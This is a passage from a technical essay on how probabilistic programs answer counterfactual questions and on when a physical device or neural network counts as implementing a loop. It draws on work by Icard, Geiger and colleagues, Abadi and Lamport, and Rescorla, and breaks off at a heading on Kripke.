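Abduction fixes the random choices that produced the observed run. The program as written made five: jump, distance 1, stay, jump, distance 3. (Icard counts six, which would be right if the program drew a distance at every step, even when the hare stays put.) With H[1] held at 0 and the same choices, the hare is at 3 at time 3, so it has not caught up and the race continues. At time 4 the tortoise is at 5, so the hare needs a jump of at least 2, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, as Icard says. All the uncertainty comes from the fourth step, for which the observed run made no choices.

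The answer depends on keeping the old choices. If we drew new ones for every step after the intervention, the hare would have caught up by time 3 with probability 235/784, or about 0.30, instead of 0. That would be the probability for races that start with the hare at 0 at time 1, without taking into account what we saw at times 2 and 3.

Icard's conditioning step builds a new program that searches for coin flips that reproduce the observations and then runs the race with them. The search has to use a separate part of the tape, because if the intervention also held H[1] at 0 during the search, the program would never find a run with H[1] = 1.

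### Matching random choices between two runs

If an intervention changes the number of iterations, it is not obvious how to match the new run's random choices with the old run's. Ibeling's definition fixes the whole sequence of coin flips and has both runs read it in order. This is exact and simple, but the new run can use a flip for a different choice than the old run did.

For example, suppose the program makes the hare jump when two flips are both 1, and after the race it reads one more flip and makes it rain if that flip is 1. In the observed run the race ends at time 3, and the next flip decides the rain. In the altered run the race continues, so the same flip becomes the first of the two that decide whether the hare jumps at step 4. If it rained, this flip is 1, and the hare catches up at time 4 with probability 1/2 × 6/7 = 3/7. If it stayed dry, this flip is 0, and the hare cannot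 jump at step 4. Rain in the observed run would thus double the hare's chance of catching up at time 4 in the altered run, although nothing in the program connects the two.

The exam program has a similar fault. If M is 0, the program draws the number of spare pencils and then the pencils the students brought. If an intervention sets M to 1, the program skips the first draw, and the flips that had determined the number of spare pencils now determine which students brought their own.

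A better method names each random choice by its place in the program's text and the number of the current iteration. The hare's choice at step 4 then has its own flips, whether or not the observed race got that far, and the rain keeps the flip it had. A choice inside nested loops needs one iteration number for each loop. The place in the text alone would not be enough, because every step would then use the same flips, and the hare would never move in three quarters of the races.

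This method is compatible with Ibeling's definition because we can divide an infinite sequence of flips into infinitely many infinite sequences and reserve one for each name. The program then has to look up flips by name instead of reading them in order.

The iteration number is not always the right name for a random choice. Suppose a machine inspects one part per iteration, and an intervention makes it inspect the third part twice, so that all later parts come one iteration late. A random choice that determines whether a part has a flaw should stay with the part, but one that determines whether the power fails at that moment should stay with the iteration. The program text does not determine what the randomness belongs to, so the modeller has to decide. The same decision arises in counterfactual resimulation, the method from molecular biology, which reuses a schedule of random times for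 each rule.

The difficulty is greatest when we remove objects. Suppose four students come to the exam, only students 1 and 2 bring pencils, and there are no spares. Would everyone have been prepared if there had been two fewer students? If we set N, the number of students, to 2, Icard's program keeps students 1 and 2, so the answer is yes. If we had numbered the students in reverse, the answer would be no. If every pair were equally likely to be absent, the probability of a yes would be 1/6. With five more students the problem does not arise, because the program keeps the original four and draws new ones. When aircraft appear as identical blips on a screen, no numbering of them is more natural than another, so a question about fewer aircraft has no definite answer until we specify which ones are missing.

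### How programming systems handle it

*Simulation Intelligence* (2021) notes that Pearl's intervention operator is easy to add to a probabilistic programming language, and that a counterfactual query combines intervention with conditioning. Systems that support counterfactual queries differ in how they carry the random choices from the observed world to the altered one.

*MultiVerse* (Perov, Graham and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that draws many possible runs and weights each one by how well it fits the observations. It then intervenes in each run and updates the variables that depend on the changed one, for instance by redrawing them. If the random jump were hidden inside the rule for H[2], redrawing H[2] would replace the observed choices with new ones and give the answer 0.30. Perov and colleagues therefore require each source of chance to be a separate variable. An intervention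 on H[1] does not affect these variables, so they keep the values that the observations gave them.

Separate noise variables also make an observation hard to reproduce by random sampling. A program that samples its random choices without using the observation would produce Icard's observed race only about once in 1,045 attempts, because the three steps have probabilities 1/28, 3/4 and 1/28. Perov and colleagues add random procedures that work backwards from an observation to the noise that must have produced it. From H[2] = 1 and H[3] = 4, such a procedure would immediately compute that the hare jumped by 3.

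One experiment compared MultiVerse with Pyro, an existing language with an intervention operator. In this setup, Pyro had to draw a second sample from its first, approximate one, which adds error. On 1,000 randomly generated models with 15 random procedures each, MultiVerse produced 5,000 samples about 14 times faster than Pyro, with an average error of about 0.005 against Pyro's 0.007. All the models had a fixed number of two-valued variables, so the experiment did not test what happens when an intervention makes a loop run longer.

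*The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) contains code in the language Omega, where every random variable is a function of a single random object, ω. A coin flip looks up the entry of ω under its own unique identifier and compares it with a threshold. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) adds an operator for interventions, so a user can ask, for example, whether a medicine that failed at one dose would have worked at twice the dose. If the original and the altered program receive the same ω, choices with the same identifier use the same entry. This avoids the mix-up between the rain and the hare, but each loop iteration still needs a new identifier, and somebody still has to decide when two choices should count as the same.

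When a language model generates text, chance determines the number of iterations, because the model picks one word or symbol after another until it picks an end marker. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* turns such a model into structural equations. At each position, the model computes a score for every possible next symbol, adds a random number to each score and picks the symbol with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, the model picks each symbol with its original probability. We can then keep the random numbers, change the model, and see what it would have written instead. The paper notes that an infinite set of possible texts needs special care, and that the equations are not unique, because other ways of adding noise give the same probabilities.

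The choice of noise affects counterfactuals even for the hare. Suppose the hare jumped at some step when its jump probability was 1/4. Would it have jumped if the probability had been 1/2? If the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the hare jump when the number is below the jump probability, the answer is certainly yes, since any number below 1/4 is also below 1/2. Gumbel noise gives the same answer. If the program uses unrelated random numbers for the two probabilities, the answer is yes with probability 1/2. All three methods make the hare jump with the right probability in either case.

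Ibeling and Icard give an example in which experiments that only set variables could not distinguish two models. X is a fair coin flip, and U is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability.

| Value of U | Model 1: Y if X = 0 | Model 1: Y if X = 1 | Model 2: Y if X = 0 | Model 2: Y if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, Y is 1 with probability 2/3 if we set X to 0, and with probability 1/3 if we set X to 1. But the probability that Y would be 0 if X were set to 0 and 1 if X were set to 1 is 1/3 in the first model and 0 in the second. An engineer could tell which model is correct by opening the machine and reading U, but not by only setting X and Y and collecting statistics.

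### Program order and causal order

*Simulation Intelligence* calls a probabilistic program "fundamentally a simulator that represents the data-generating process". If that were always true, any program with the right probabilities would also be a causal model. Ibeling and Icard refute this with two very short programs. One flips a fair coin for X and copies X to Y. The other flips a coin for Y and copies Y to X. In both, X and Y are equal, and each is 1 half the time, so no amount of output could tell the programs apart. But they respond differently to interventions. A program that copies one flip to both variables has the same outputs again and responds in yet another way:

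| Program | Probability that Y is 1 if X is held at 1 | Probability that X is 1 if Y is held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X := flip; Y := X | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y := flip; X := Y | 1/2 | 1 |
| Z := flip; X := Z; Y := Z | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose Z in the last program is a square on the random tape rather than a variable. The causal graph then has no arrows, yet X and Y always agree, so we cannot tell from the graph which variables are independent. Icard suggests either including the coin flips in the graph or allowing each flip to affect only one variable directly. These rules make the graph a reliable guide to the program's own probabilities, but we cannot use them to determine whether the program's arrows point the right way, because both copying programs obey them.

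A program can also generate a loop's values in the reverse of their causal order. Suppose b is 8 and a is 10 or 12 with equal probability. The subtraction program draws A_0 and computes A_1 = A_0 − 8, which is 2 or 4. Another program draws 2 or 4 for A_1 and then computes A_0 = A_1 + 8. Both programs give A_0 and A_1 the same joint distribution. Setting A_1 to 6 in the subtraction program leaves A_0 unchanged, as it would in a real device, because the input came before the change. In the backward program, A_0 becomes 14, so a change made halfway through the run would alter the input. With random choices of the right probabilities, a programmer can generate a finite set of random variables in any order, so the order of a program's lines is not evidence of causal order.

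Ibeling and Icard (2019) acknowledge that a causal reading of a generative model is not always appropriate, and that there should be a reason to think its parameters correspond to parts of the real process. They intend their conditions on programs to pick out candidates for causal models, and the two copying programs and the two versions of the subtraction step can all meet those conditions. To choose between candidates, we need evidence from outside the program, such as knowledge of how the device works or the result of changing one of its parts while it runs.

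## What it takes for a system to implement a loop

Even if we know how a device works and what happens when somebody changes one of its parts, we need a standard for when a device matches a program before we can conclude that it runs the subtraction program. Geiger and colleagues define one as a relation between two causal models, a low-level model L of the device and a high-level model H of the computation. To apply this definition to a physical device, we first have to choose variables to describe the device, which is difficult when the program has a loop.

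### Exact transformation

As an example, suppose a processor has two registers, each of which stores one number. Register P holds a and register Q holds b. Each iteration takes four clock cycles. The processor compares the registers in the first cycle and writes the new value in the fourth. For now, we assume that it keeps comparing the numbers once they are equal, without changing them. The low-level model has variables P_n and Q_n for the contents of the registers after n cycles, and others for the stored comparison and the next instruction. The high-level model has variables A_t and B_t for every t, with the equations of the unrolled loop.

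An exact transformation consists of two maps. The map τ turns an assignment of values to the low-level variables into an assignment to the high-level variables, and the map ω turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. For every low-level intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the low-level model after the intervention i, and Run gives a model's solution. We can intervene on the device, let it run and translate the outcome, or we can translate the intervention and run the program under it. The equation requires both routes to give the same answer.

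For the processor, τ reads A_t from P_{4t} and B_t from Q_{4t}, and ω maps "set P_4 to 6" to "set A_1 to 6". On the input (12,8), setting P_4 to 6 gives (6,8) after 4 cycles, (6,2) after 8, (4,2) after 12 and (2,2) after 16. The program goes through the same states when A_1 is set to 6, so the equation holds for this intervention. It must also hold for every other setting of P_{4t} and Q_{4t}, alone or in combination.

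Both maps can be partial, so some low-level interventions need no counterpart. Suppose the processor has reached (4,8) and has just recorded that b is larger. If an intervention then sets a to 9, the processor subtracts 9 from 8 and stores −1, which no change to A_1 makes the program do. The map ω leaves out P_5, so the claim that the processor runs the program does not cover interventions at that moment.

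Both maps must also be surjective, meaning that every high-level assignment and every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. A device that can reproduce only the run on (12,8) fails this test. Finally, the chosen interventions on each side must combine as ordinary settings of variables do. *Causal Abstraction* reduces this requirement to two laws. Setting two different variables in either order gives the same result, and setting one variable twice has the same effect as making only the later setting.

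### Constructive abstraction

An exact transformation can relate whole assignments in any way that satisfies the equation. A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each high-level variable X has its own set of low-level variables, called a cell, and a map π_X from the cell's values to the values of X. The cells must not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none. The maps π_X together determine τ and ω.

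A real register stores a number as a row of voltages. Suppose P has four voltages, representing the binary digits of a. The cell for A_1 contains these four voltages after 4 cycles. Its map might send voltages below 1 volt to 0 and voltages above 2 volts to 1, and be undefined from 1 to 2 volts. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 6 is 0110. To set A_1 to 6, an engineer can apply any voltages that map to 0110.

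*Causal Abstraction* proves that every such alignment amounts to three operations in sequence. In this example, we first drop the variables that belong to no cell, such as the registers in the middle of an iteration. We then merge the four voltages into one variable, and finally merge all combinations of voltages that stand for the same number.

Geiger and colleagues give an example with a small hand-built neural network and their circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. The circuit's variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and its cell in the network has two units. One unit holds the first input minus the second, the other holds the second minus the first, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The two units are therefore equal exactly when the first two inputs are equal.

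### Abstraction under translation

Some devices keep the right information but spread it across their parts. Suppose another processor stores a in register U and the sum a + b in register V. On (12,8), its registers hold (12,20), then (4,12), then (4,8). The value of b is V − U, so the cell for b would need both registers, but U is already in the cell for a.

Geiger and colleagues first allow a translation, a bijective map from the values of one set of variables to those of another, which loses no information. Replacing (U, V) with (U, V − U) gives variables for a and b, and a constructive abstraction can then proceed as before.

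The translation changes how to intervene on a. Setting U to 6 after the first iteration leaves V at 12, so a and b are both 6, the loop ends, and the result is 6. Changing a alone requires setting U to 6 and also replacing the rule for V with one that gives 6 plus the value b would have had. Then U = 6 and V = 14, from which the device computes the correct result, 2. Geiger and colleagues call such changes to a model's rules interventionals, and setting a variable to a fixed value is a special case.

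They call H an abstraction under translation of L, relative to a class C of translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L that belongs to C. They define a system as implementing a computation if the computation's causal model is an abstraction under translation of the system's causal model, for a suitable class C. Their definition does not specify which class is suitable.

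### Iterations of different lengths

So far every iteration has taken four cycles, but the two branches of a loop often take different numbers of cycles. Suppose the processor with registers P and Q takes three cycles when a is larger and four when b is larger.

| Input | States | Cycles per iteration | Registers first hold (A_2, B_2) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12,4) | (12,4), (8,4), (4,4) | 3, 3 | 6 cycles |
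| (12,8) | (12,8), (4,8), (4,4) | 3, 4 | 7 cycles |
| (4,12) | (4,12), (4,8), (4,4) | 4, 4 | 8 cycles |

A constructive abstraction has to assign A_2 its cell in advance, but the cycle that holds A_2 depends on the input and on interventions. Setting a to 9 after the first iteration on (12,8) makes the second iteration take three cycles, so A_2 appears after 6 cycles instead of 7.

Enlarging the cells does not work for long runs. A_2 could have a cell that contains the registers after 6, 7 and 8 cycles, with a map that uses the instruction variable to choose among them. But after 39 cycles, the processor may have finished 10, 11, 12 or 13 iterations, depending on how many of them were slow. Every sequence of branches occurs for some input, because we can run the program backwards from any pair by adding one number to the other. So there are four runs, one for each of these counts, in which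 the last finished iteration and the next one both subtract from a. In each run, P holds the required value only after 39, 40 and 41 cycles. The four variables A_10, A_11, A_12 and A_13 would each need at least one of these three moments in its own cell, which is impossible because cells must not overlap.

This proof assumes that the map for A_t reads a value the register actually holds. A map that calculates the value from earlier contents can avoid the problem, but such maps make implementation far too easy, as the copying device below shows.

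A better solution is to index the low-level variables by comparison instead of by cycle, so that P[t] is the content of the register when the processor starts its comparison for the (t+1)th time. The cell for A_t is then P[t]. An engineer can intervene on it by pausing the processor at the comparison instruction and changing the register, as programmers do with a debugger. The modeller has to know that the device keeps returning to one instruction, but anyone can check that fact about the device.

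A translation could make the same change by recoding the history of the registers as a list of states at successive comparisons and a list of the times between them. This recoding is not linear, because the values of some variables determine which cycle supplies the third state, so a class C that contains only linear maps would exclude it. The recoding would also have to cover histories in which the processor never returns to the comparison.

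A third method is to merge variables, as *Causal Abstraction* does for bubble sort, so that each position in the list has a single variable for its final value. The timing of the passes then doesn't matter, but the high-level model no longer includes the steps.

### Refinement mappings

Researchers who verify programs have another way to relate systems that run at different speeds. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, describe a system by its states, initial states and possible transitions. Each state has a visible part, such as the input and the displayed result, and an internal part. A supplementary condition can require progress, for example that a result eventually appears. For Abadi and Lamport, one system implements another if the second allows every visible sequence the first can produce. Sequences count as the same if they differ only by finite repetitions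 of a state, which they call stuttering.

To prove that one system implements another, they look for a refinement mapping, a function f from the states of the lower-level system to those of the higher-level one. It must meet four conditions:

1. f leaves the visible part of each state unchanged.
2. f turns initial states into initial states.
3. f turns every transition into a transition of the higher-level system or into no change.
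4. f turns every complete run into one that satisfies the higher-level system's supplementary condition.

For the processor with unequal branches, f can keep the registers and ignore the rest. On (12,8), f maps the states after 0 to 7 cycles to (12,8) three times, (4,8) four times and (4,4) once. Removing the repetitions gives the program's run. Because f depends only on the current state, it can be defined without working out in advance which cycle belongs to which iteration.

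A badly timed change to a leads to the transition from (9,8) to (9,−1), which breaks the third condition. To satisfy the condition, the modeller must exclude states in which the stored comparison disagrees with the registers, much as ω excludes interventions in the middle of an iteration.

Abadi and Lamport do not discuss interventions, but their third condition covers every listed transition, including those that no normal run reaches. So if someone changes the processor's state once, to a listed state, its later transitions still match the program's. Holding a variable fixed is different because it changes the transitions themselves. We have to check whether f also maps the processor with a blocked register to the program with a blocked variable. Here it does. With a held at 3 and b starting at 12, b goes to 9, then 6, then 3 in both.

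A single function from one system's states to another's cannot always account for a difference in speed. In Abadi and Lamport's example, two clocks display hours and minutes but hide the seconds. One advances by 1 second at each step and the other by 10. Rounding the seconds down to a multiple of 10 maps the 1-second clock to the 10-second clock; the result stays the same for nine steps and changes on the tenth. No function maps the 10-second clock to the 1-second clock, because the 10-second clock takes too few steps between one displayed minute and the next. Likewise, a device that goes from (12,4) straight to (4,4) has no state that could stand for (8,4).

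They address this by adding auxiliary variables to the lower-level system's description without changing its visible behaviour. A history variable records past states. A prophecy variable settles future choices early and can also add repetitions. Abadi and Lamport prove that, under three technical conditions, adding these variables always makes a refinement mapping possible if the lower-level system implements the higher-level one. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, write that the original prophecy variables were difficult to use and offer a simpler kind. Manolios uses stuttering simulation, which accounts for the choices open to a system at each state, and proves without Abadi and Lamport's conditions that a mapping exists whenever one system refines another.

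These theorems are useful for proving that a product meets its specification, but they are too permissive to show that a device implements a loop. A device that looks up greatest common divisors in a table gives the same visible results as the subtraction program. If we add auxiliary variables that carry out the subtractions, we can map the device to the program, although no part of the device ever held (4,8). A refinement mapping is evidence about a device's inner workings only if it is defined on states that the device really has.

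### Matching the end of the loop

Abadi and Lamport count a run as terminating if it reaches a state and repeats it forever. By this definition, the subtraction program's endless run on (3,0) counts as terminating if the state consists only of a and b. The state must also include whether the program has returned to distinguish this run from a finished one.

A device then needs something that corresponds to returning. Suppose the processor has a "done" line, a wire that it switches on when it leaves the loop. The line must turn on exactly when the program would return, including after interventions. If somebody changes a from 4 to 6 after the first iteration on (12,8), the line must stay off until the registers hold (2,2).

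After a loop finishes, most processors soon reuse its registers for other work. A map that always reads a and b from P and Q would then count unrelated numbers as further steps of the loop. The map should read the registers only while the done line is off, and afterwards read the result from wherever the processor keeps it. The step-indexed model left open whether the loop restarts if a is changed after the program has returned. On a device, we can test this by changing P after the done line turns on.

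An exact transformation must also assign some outcome to runs that never end. *Causal Abstraction* treats the equation as false if τ is undefined on the device's solution, although the modeller may instead use a special value. The variables O_t, which record whether the program has returned by step t, are easy to include because each corresponds to the done line at one moment. A single result variable R is harder. Its cell would contain the output register at every moment, and its value would be "undefined" if the register stayed empty forever. Setting R to "undefined" would therefore require setting infinitely many low-level variables. *Causal Abstraction* allows only finitely many to be set at once, so this high-level intervention would have no low-level counterpart and ω would not be surjective.

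Observation alone cannot establish that a device matches an endless run. On (3,2), if somebody holds a at 3, the program never returns, and an observer sees only that the done line has stayed off so far. To conclude that it will stay off, we need to know that only a comparison of equal numbers can switch it on and that the registers will keep holding 3 and 2. A match on halting therefore depends on knowing how each step works. (A real device also has limited memory and eventually breaks, which is a separate problem.)

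### The triviality objection

The warming rock that seemed to be a NOT gate can just as easily seem to run a loop. If we label three of its temperatures (12,8), (4,8) and (4,4), it goes through the same states as the subtraction program. Putnam's and Searle's triviality arguments rely on mappings like this, and Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss. In their account, the arguments rely on states without inner structure and very weak requirements for the labels.

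The equation for exact transformation already excludes the rock, because the equation has to hold for all inputs and all one-time settings, and nobody can put the rock into a state from which it would go on to (6,2).

Chalmers replied to the objection with combinatorial state automata, in which a state is a list of components instead of a single item. To implement one, a system must have a separate part for each component, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror the automaton's rules. For the subtraction program, the components could be a and b. The next value of a must then depend causally on the parts for both a and b. A rock with only a temperature has no such parts. Constructive abstraction similarly requires non-overlapping cells.

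Translations weaken this reply, because they can regroup a system's parts before we assign them to components. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any translation of each layer of a neural network, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
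2. Different inputs never produce the same values in a layer.
3. Every output can result from some values in each layer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in their causal order.
5. The network gives the right output for the task.

The second condition means that each layer contains all the information about the input, so a translation can label each state of the layer with the values the algorithm's variables would have on the input that produced it. The third condition ensures that some state leads to the right output when an intervention mixes values from different inputs. The theorem covers only interventions of this kind, which set variables to values that some input, or an earlier intervention of the same kind, would produce.

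Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are realistic. They prove, for example, that randomly initialised transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second condition if we ignore rounding. In experiments, they also found nearly perfect maps from untrained networks to an algorithm.

The theorem does not cover every device with a loop. Sutter and colleagues consider only acyclic algorithms, and a network with finitely many layers can implement a loop only if we unroll it to some bound. Our first processor, which takes four cycles per iteration, also violates the second condition. It holds (4,8) after one iteration on both (12,8) and (4,12), so its registers no longer distinguish the two inputs. No map can then make the registers stand for a variable that differs between the two inputs, such as the pair in the binary algorithm after its first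 halving, which is (6,4) for the first input and (2,6) for the second. A device that overwrites its data therefore leaves less room for arbitrary interpretation than one that keeps everything.

### A device that only copies

A device that keeps all of its input can match even the subtraction program without subtracting. One such device has a row of stages, each of which holds three positive integers x, y and w. Each later stage copies its numbers from the one before. After the last stage, the device looks up the greatest common divisor of x and y in a table.

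We now translate the numbers in stage t into (A_t, B_t), the pair that the subtraction program would reach from (x, y) after t iterations. On (12,8), every stage holds 12 and 8, but stage 1 stands for (4,8) and stage 2 for (4,4). Many triples of x, y and w stand for the same pair, so the translation needs an extra variable to tell them apart. Such a variable always exists because w can be any positive integer, so infinitely many triples stand for each pair. Adding this variable makes the translation bijective, but the variable does not belong to any cell.

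The device also matches the program under interventions. To set A_1 to 6 on (12,8), we put numbers in stage 1 that one iteration turns into (6,8), such as 14 and 8. The later stages copy these numbers and stand for (6,2), (4,2) and (2,2), and the table gives 2. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition with unrestricted translations, the copying device therefore implements every iteration of the subtraction program, up to the number of stages in the device.

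The translation performs the computation. It uses a different rule for each stage, and the rule for stage t runs the program for t iterations. If we required one rule for all stages, the device would not count as implementing the program, because stages with the same numbers would have to stand for the same pair, while the program changes (12,8) to (4,8). We have good reason to require one rule, since the program uses the same two variables, test and subtractions in every iteration. Our two-register processors also use the same registers each time, so the rule for reading a and b need not mention the iteration.

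Requiring a single translation rule is not quite enough. Suppose w counts the stages and another number takes over its old role. A single rule could then be "run the program from (x,y) for w iterations". To exclude such rules, we also have to limit the translation to a fixed amount of work, however large the numbers are, just as we did to keep a single equation from containing the whole loop. With simple arithmetic, at least, no fixed formula gives the pair after w iterations. The program always reaches its final pair from (x,y) within x + y iterations, so such a formula would give the greatest common divisor when w is x + y, which the theorem of van den Dries and Moschovakis rules out.

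Despite the triviality problem, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept abstraction under translation as an account of implementation, whatever the class C, because it guarantees control in principle. Every intervention on the program has an operation on the device with the matching effect. They think that restricting translations to "natural" ones, or relying on an independent theory of what a system's states represent, would require going beyond the idea that causal explanation is about control and what-if questions.

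They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain little. We usually want to predict what a system will do on untested inputs, or after it has learned more. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing each pair separately and then comparing the answers, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that follows how the system works gives us reason to expect this, but a contrived one does not.

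For loops, this kind of prediction is hard to separate from the claim of implementation, because the claim that a device runs the subtraction program covers runs of every length. If each iteration has its own map, ten successful iterations are no evidence about the eleventh, because we have not yet chosen its map. If one rule of limited complexity covers every iteration, the eleventh tests that rule. Geiger and colleagues could add both requirements to their definition through the choice of C, and they expect suitable restrictions to vary with the system and the task.

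### What each kind of model provides

To claim that a system implements a loop, we need variables that we can match with parts of the system, interventions on those variables, some treatment of halting, and preferably a rule for each step. The families of models differ on all four.

| Model of the program | Variables to map | Defined interventions | Halting | Mechanism for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
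| Finite equations | Yes, but one for each iteration only up to a bound | Yes | Only up to the bound | Only up to the bound |
| Infinite equations with a time map | Yes, for every iteration | Yes | Yes, with one variable for each stage | Yes |
| Outcome tables | Yes, including the result | Only those the modeller allows | Yes, the result can be "undefined" | No, but a rich table determines them |
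| Programs | Yes, but one variable takes many values in a run | Holding fixed; one-time settings need a variable for each value | Yes, the program stops or runs on | Yes, the instructions |
| Probabilistic programs | Yes, including the random choices | As for programs, with a rule for reusing random choices | Yes, with a probability | Yes, but their order may not be causal |

The equation for exact transformation involves only the outcomes of interventions, so we could replace Run on either side with a table of outcomes. If the table covers all settings of A_t and B_t, any device that matches it must also take the right single steps. But a table gives us no reason to expect a device to match it beyond the interventions that somebody has tried. With equations or instructions, we can check the few mechanisms that produce each step and infer the remaining outcomes, including that a run will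 never end.

Finite equations can support narrower claims. Matching R = gcd(a,b), for example, shows only what a device computes, and even the copying device matches it. An unrolled model with four copies of the loop body can support a claim about the first four iterations.

A program contains the loop itself, but the definition of implementation needs a single value for each variable, and a program variable such as a takes many values during a run. If we give each value its own variable and let the program keep writing after the loop ends, then by the equivalence theorem of Ibeling and Icard, the program gives the same answers as an infinite system of equations, and we can use either as the high-level model. A program that detects blocked writes has no matching equations, and a device could match it only if the device also responded to the blocking.

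Geiger and colleagues leave probability out for simplicity. A natural extension would compare distributions instead of single solutions. To match the program that skips subtractions at random, a faulty processor would have to finish within any given number of iterations with the same probability as the program, with and without interventions. Even if these probabilities matched, we would not know what the processor would have done if we had intervened in a particular run we observed. To determine that, we have to find the source of the faults in the device and map it to the program's random choices.

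## Finite devices and unbounded programs

The infinite equations for the subtraction program have a variable for every natural number t, and each variable can hold a whole number of any size. No device we could build has that many states, so it is unclear whether we ever need those equations to make a claim about a device, and whether any device can implement an unbounded loop.

### A finite model of an 8-bit device

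Suppose the registers P and Q each hold eight binary digits, so each can store the numbers from 0 to 255. There are 255 × 255 = 65,025 pairs of positive inputs. No run takes more than 254 iterations, and the run on (255,1) takes that many. An unrolled model with 254 copies of the loop body is therefore correct for every input. It needs 510 variables for the states, and a table with 65,536 rows can replace each equation.

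One-time settings can make a run longer. If an engineer sets a back to 255 after the 254th iteration on (255,1), the device needs another 254 iterations. A run with k one-time settings, all to positive numbers, takes at most 254(k + 1) iterations, so a larger finite model covers those runs too.

Other interventions prevent the run from ending. If a is held at 5 and b starts at 8, the registers reach (5,3) and stay there. The two registers have only 65,536 possible combinations of contents. If the device completes 65,536 iterations without halting, it has been in some state at least twice, and since the same state always leads to the same next state, it will cycle forever. (A full count would include every other part that stores information.) The halting problem is therefore solvable for a device with a known, finite number of states and fixed rules. A monitor for the two registers needs only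 a 17-bit counter, one bit longer than the 16 bits it watches. In practice, the check soon becomes impossible as memory grows. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory stores about 69 billion bits, and no monitor could count up to 2 to that power.

For any finite number of interventions on the 8-bit device, some finite model therefore correctly describes what happens. The infinite model's remaining variables correspond to nothing in the device.

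### Which program the device runs

At least four programs give the right answer on all 65,025 pairs:

- the subtraction program for all positive integers
- the same loop with a and b limited to numbers up to 255
- a loop that counts its iterations and stops after 255 of them
- a lookup table with 65,025 answers

To compare them, suppose a table device keeps its inputs in P and Q and looks up the answer only after the engineer has intervened. The programs return these results:

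| Intervention | Unbounded loop | Loop on numbers up to 255 | Loop that stops after 255 iterations | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12,8), b set to 6 after one iteration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| (12,8), a held at 5 | never returns | never returns | 5 | 1 |
| (255,1), a set back to 255 after 254 iterations | 1 | 1 | 254 | 1 |

In the first row, the loops have already changed a to 4, so the new pair is (4,6). The table device still holds 12, so it looks up (12,6). The table and the loops also respond differently to damage. If the step that subtracts from a stops working, a loop gives the right answer only when a divides b, which is true of 1,457 of the 65,025 pairs. One wrong table entry affects only one pair.

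The loop that counts its iterations differs from the other two loops whenever an intervention makes a run longer than 255 iterations. A device without a counter does not match the counting loop.

No intervention on the device can distinguish the unbounded loop from the loop restricted to numbers up to 255. Both use the same test and the same subtractions. An engineer can set the registers only to numbers from 0 to 255, and subtracting a smaller number in that range from a larger one never gives a number outside it. The two programs therefore go through the same states after any series of register settings.

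### Maps that must reach every number

Under Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation, the device seems to implement the bounded loop rather than the unbounded one. The definition requires the maps from the device to the program to be surjective, so every value of every program variable needs a counterpart in the device. In the unbounded loop, A_0 has infinitely many possible values, but an 8-digit register has only 256 patterns. Using more of the device's parts for A_0 does not help, because all its parts together still have finitely many distinguishable states. A map could assign a different integer to each of infinitely many voltages, but electrical noise would prevent the device from distinguishing them all.

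The maps may be partial, which lets a modeller ignore some states of the device but not values of the program's variables. Chalmers's definition has the same consequence, since it requires a one-to-one mapping from the computation's formal states to types of physical state. His combinatorial automata, whose states have several components, make it easier to tell the loop from the table, because a and b must be separate parts that change in the right way. But an automaton that describes the unbounded loop needs infinitely many states, whether or not those states have components.

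We could drop surjectivity and require the two models to agree only on values the device can hold. The 8-bit device would then match the unbounded loop, but it would also match infinitely many programs that agree with the loop up to 255 and differ beyond it. One such program returns 0 whenever an input is above 255, and another first replaces each input with its remainder after division by 256. Surjectivity excludes all of these programs along with the unbounded loop, so anyone who drops it needs a separate reason to choose the loop over the rest.

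### Only the bounded program

Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, defends the strict view that a device implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes the device. Every state in the model must be a possible state of the device, and the device must reliably move between states as the model prescribes. Computer scientists often describe a desktop computer with a model that has infinite memory, which Rescorla compares to physicists' use of frictionless surfaces. Such a model can be useful, he writes, but the computer "does not literally realize the model".

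The comparison makes the infinite model look more harmless than it is. A block on smooth ice slides nearly as a frictionless model predicts, and the error grows gradually. The 8-bit device agrees with the unbounded loop perfectly up to 255 but can be completely wrong above that. If 260 arrives on nine wires and the register drops the leftmost digit, which stands for 256, the register holds 4, and the device returns 1 instead of 13 on (260,13).

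On the strict view, an 8-bit and a 16-bit processor with the same loop implement different programs, which is a problem because the second seems to be just a larger version of the first. Rescorla offers a possible answer by arguing that a program's text sets conditions on a device only through the way people use the text to describe devices. A programmer who declares a and b to be 8-digit numbers uses the text to describe one bounded loop, and a programmer who declares them to be 16-digit numbers uses it to describe another. The two processors then share a text and a method but have different sets of states. This answer works well for computers that people have programmed, but it is less helpful for a brain, since nobody has written a text that says how large its numbers may be.

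What the registers represent does not decide between the two loops either. Geiger and colleagues mention the philosopher Oron Shagrir and Rescorla among those whose accounts of representation might narrow down which computation a system implements, but each of the 256 patterns in a register stands for the same number in both loops.

### Kripke's argument about machines

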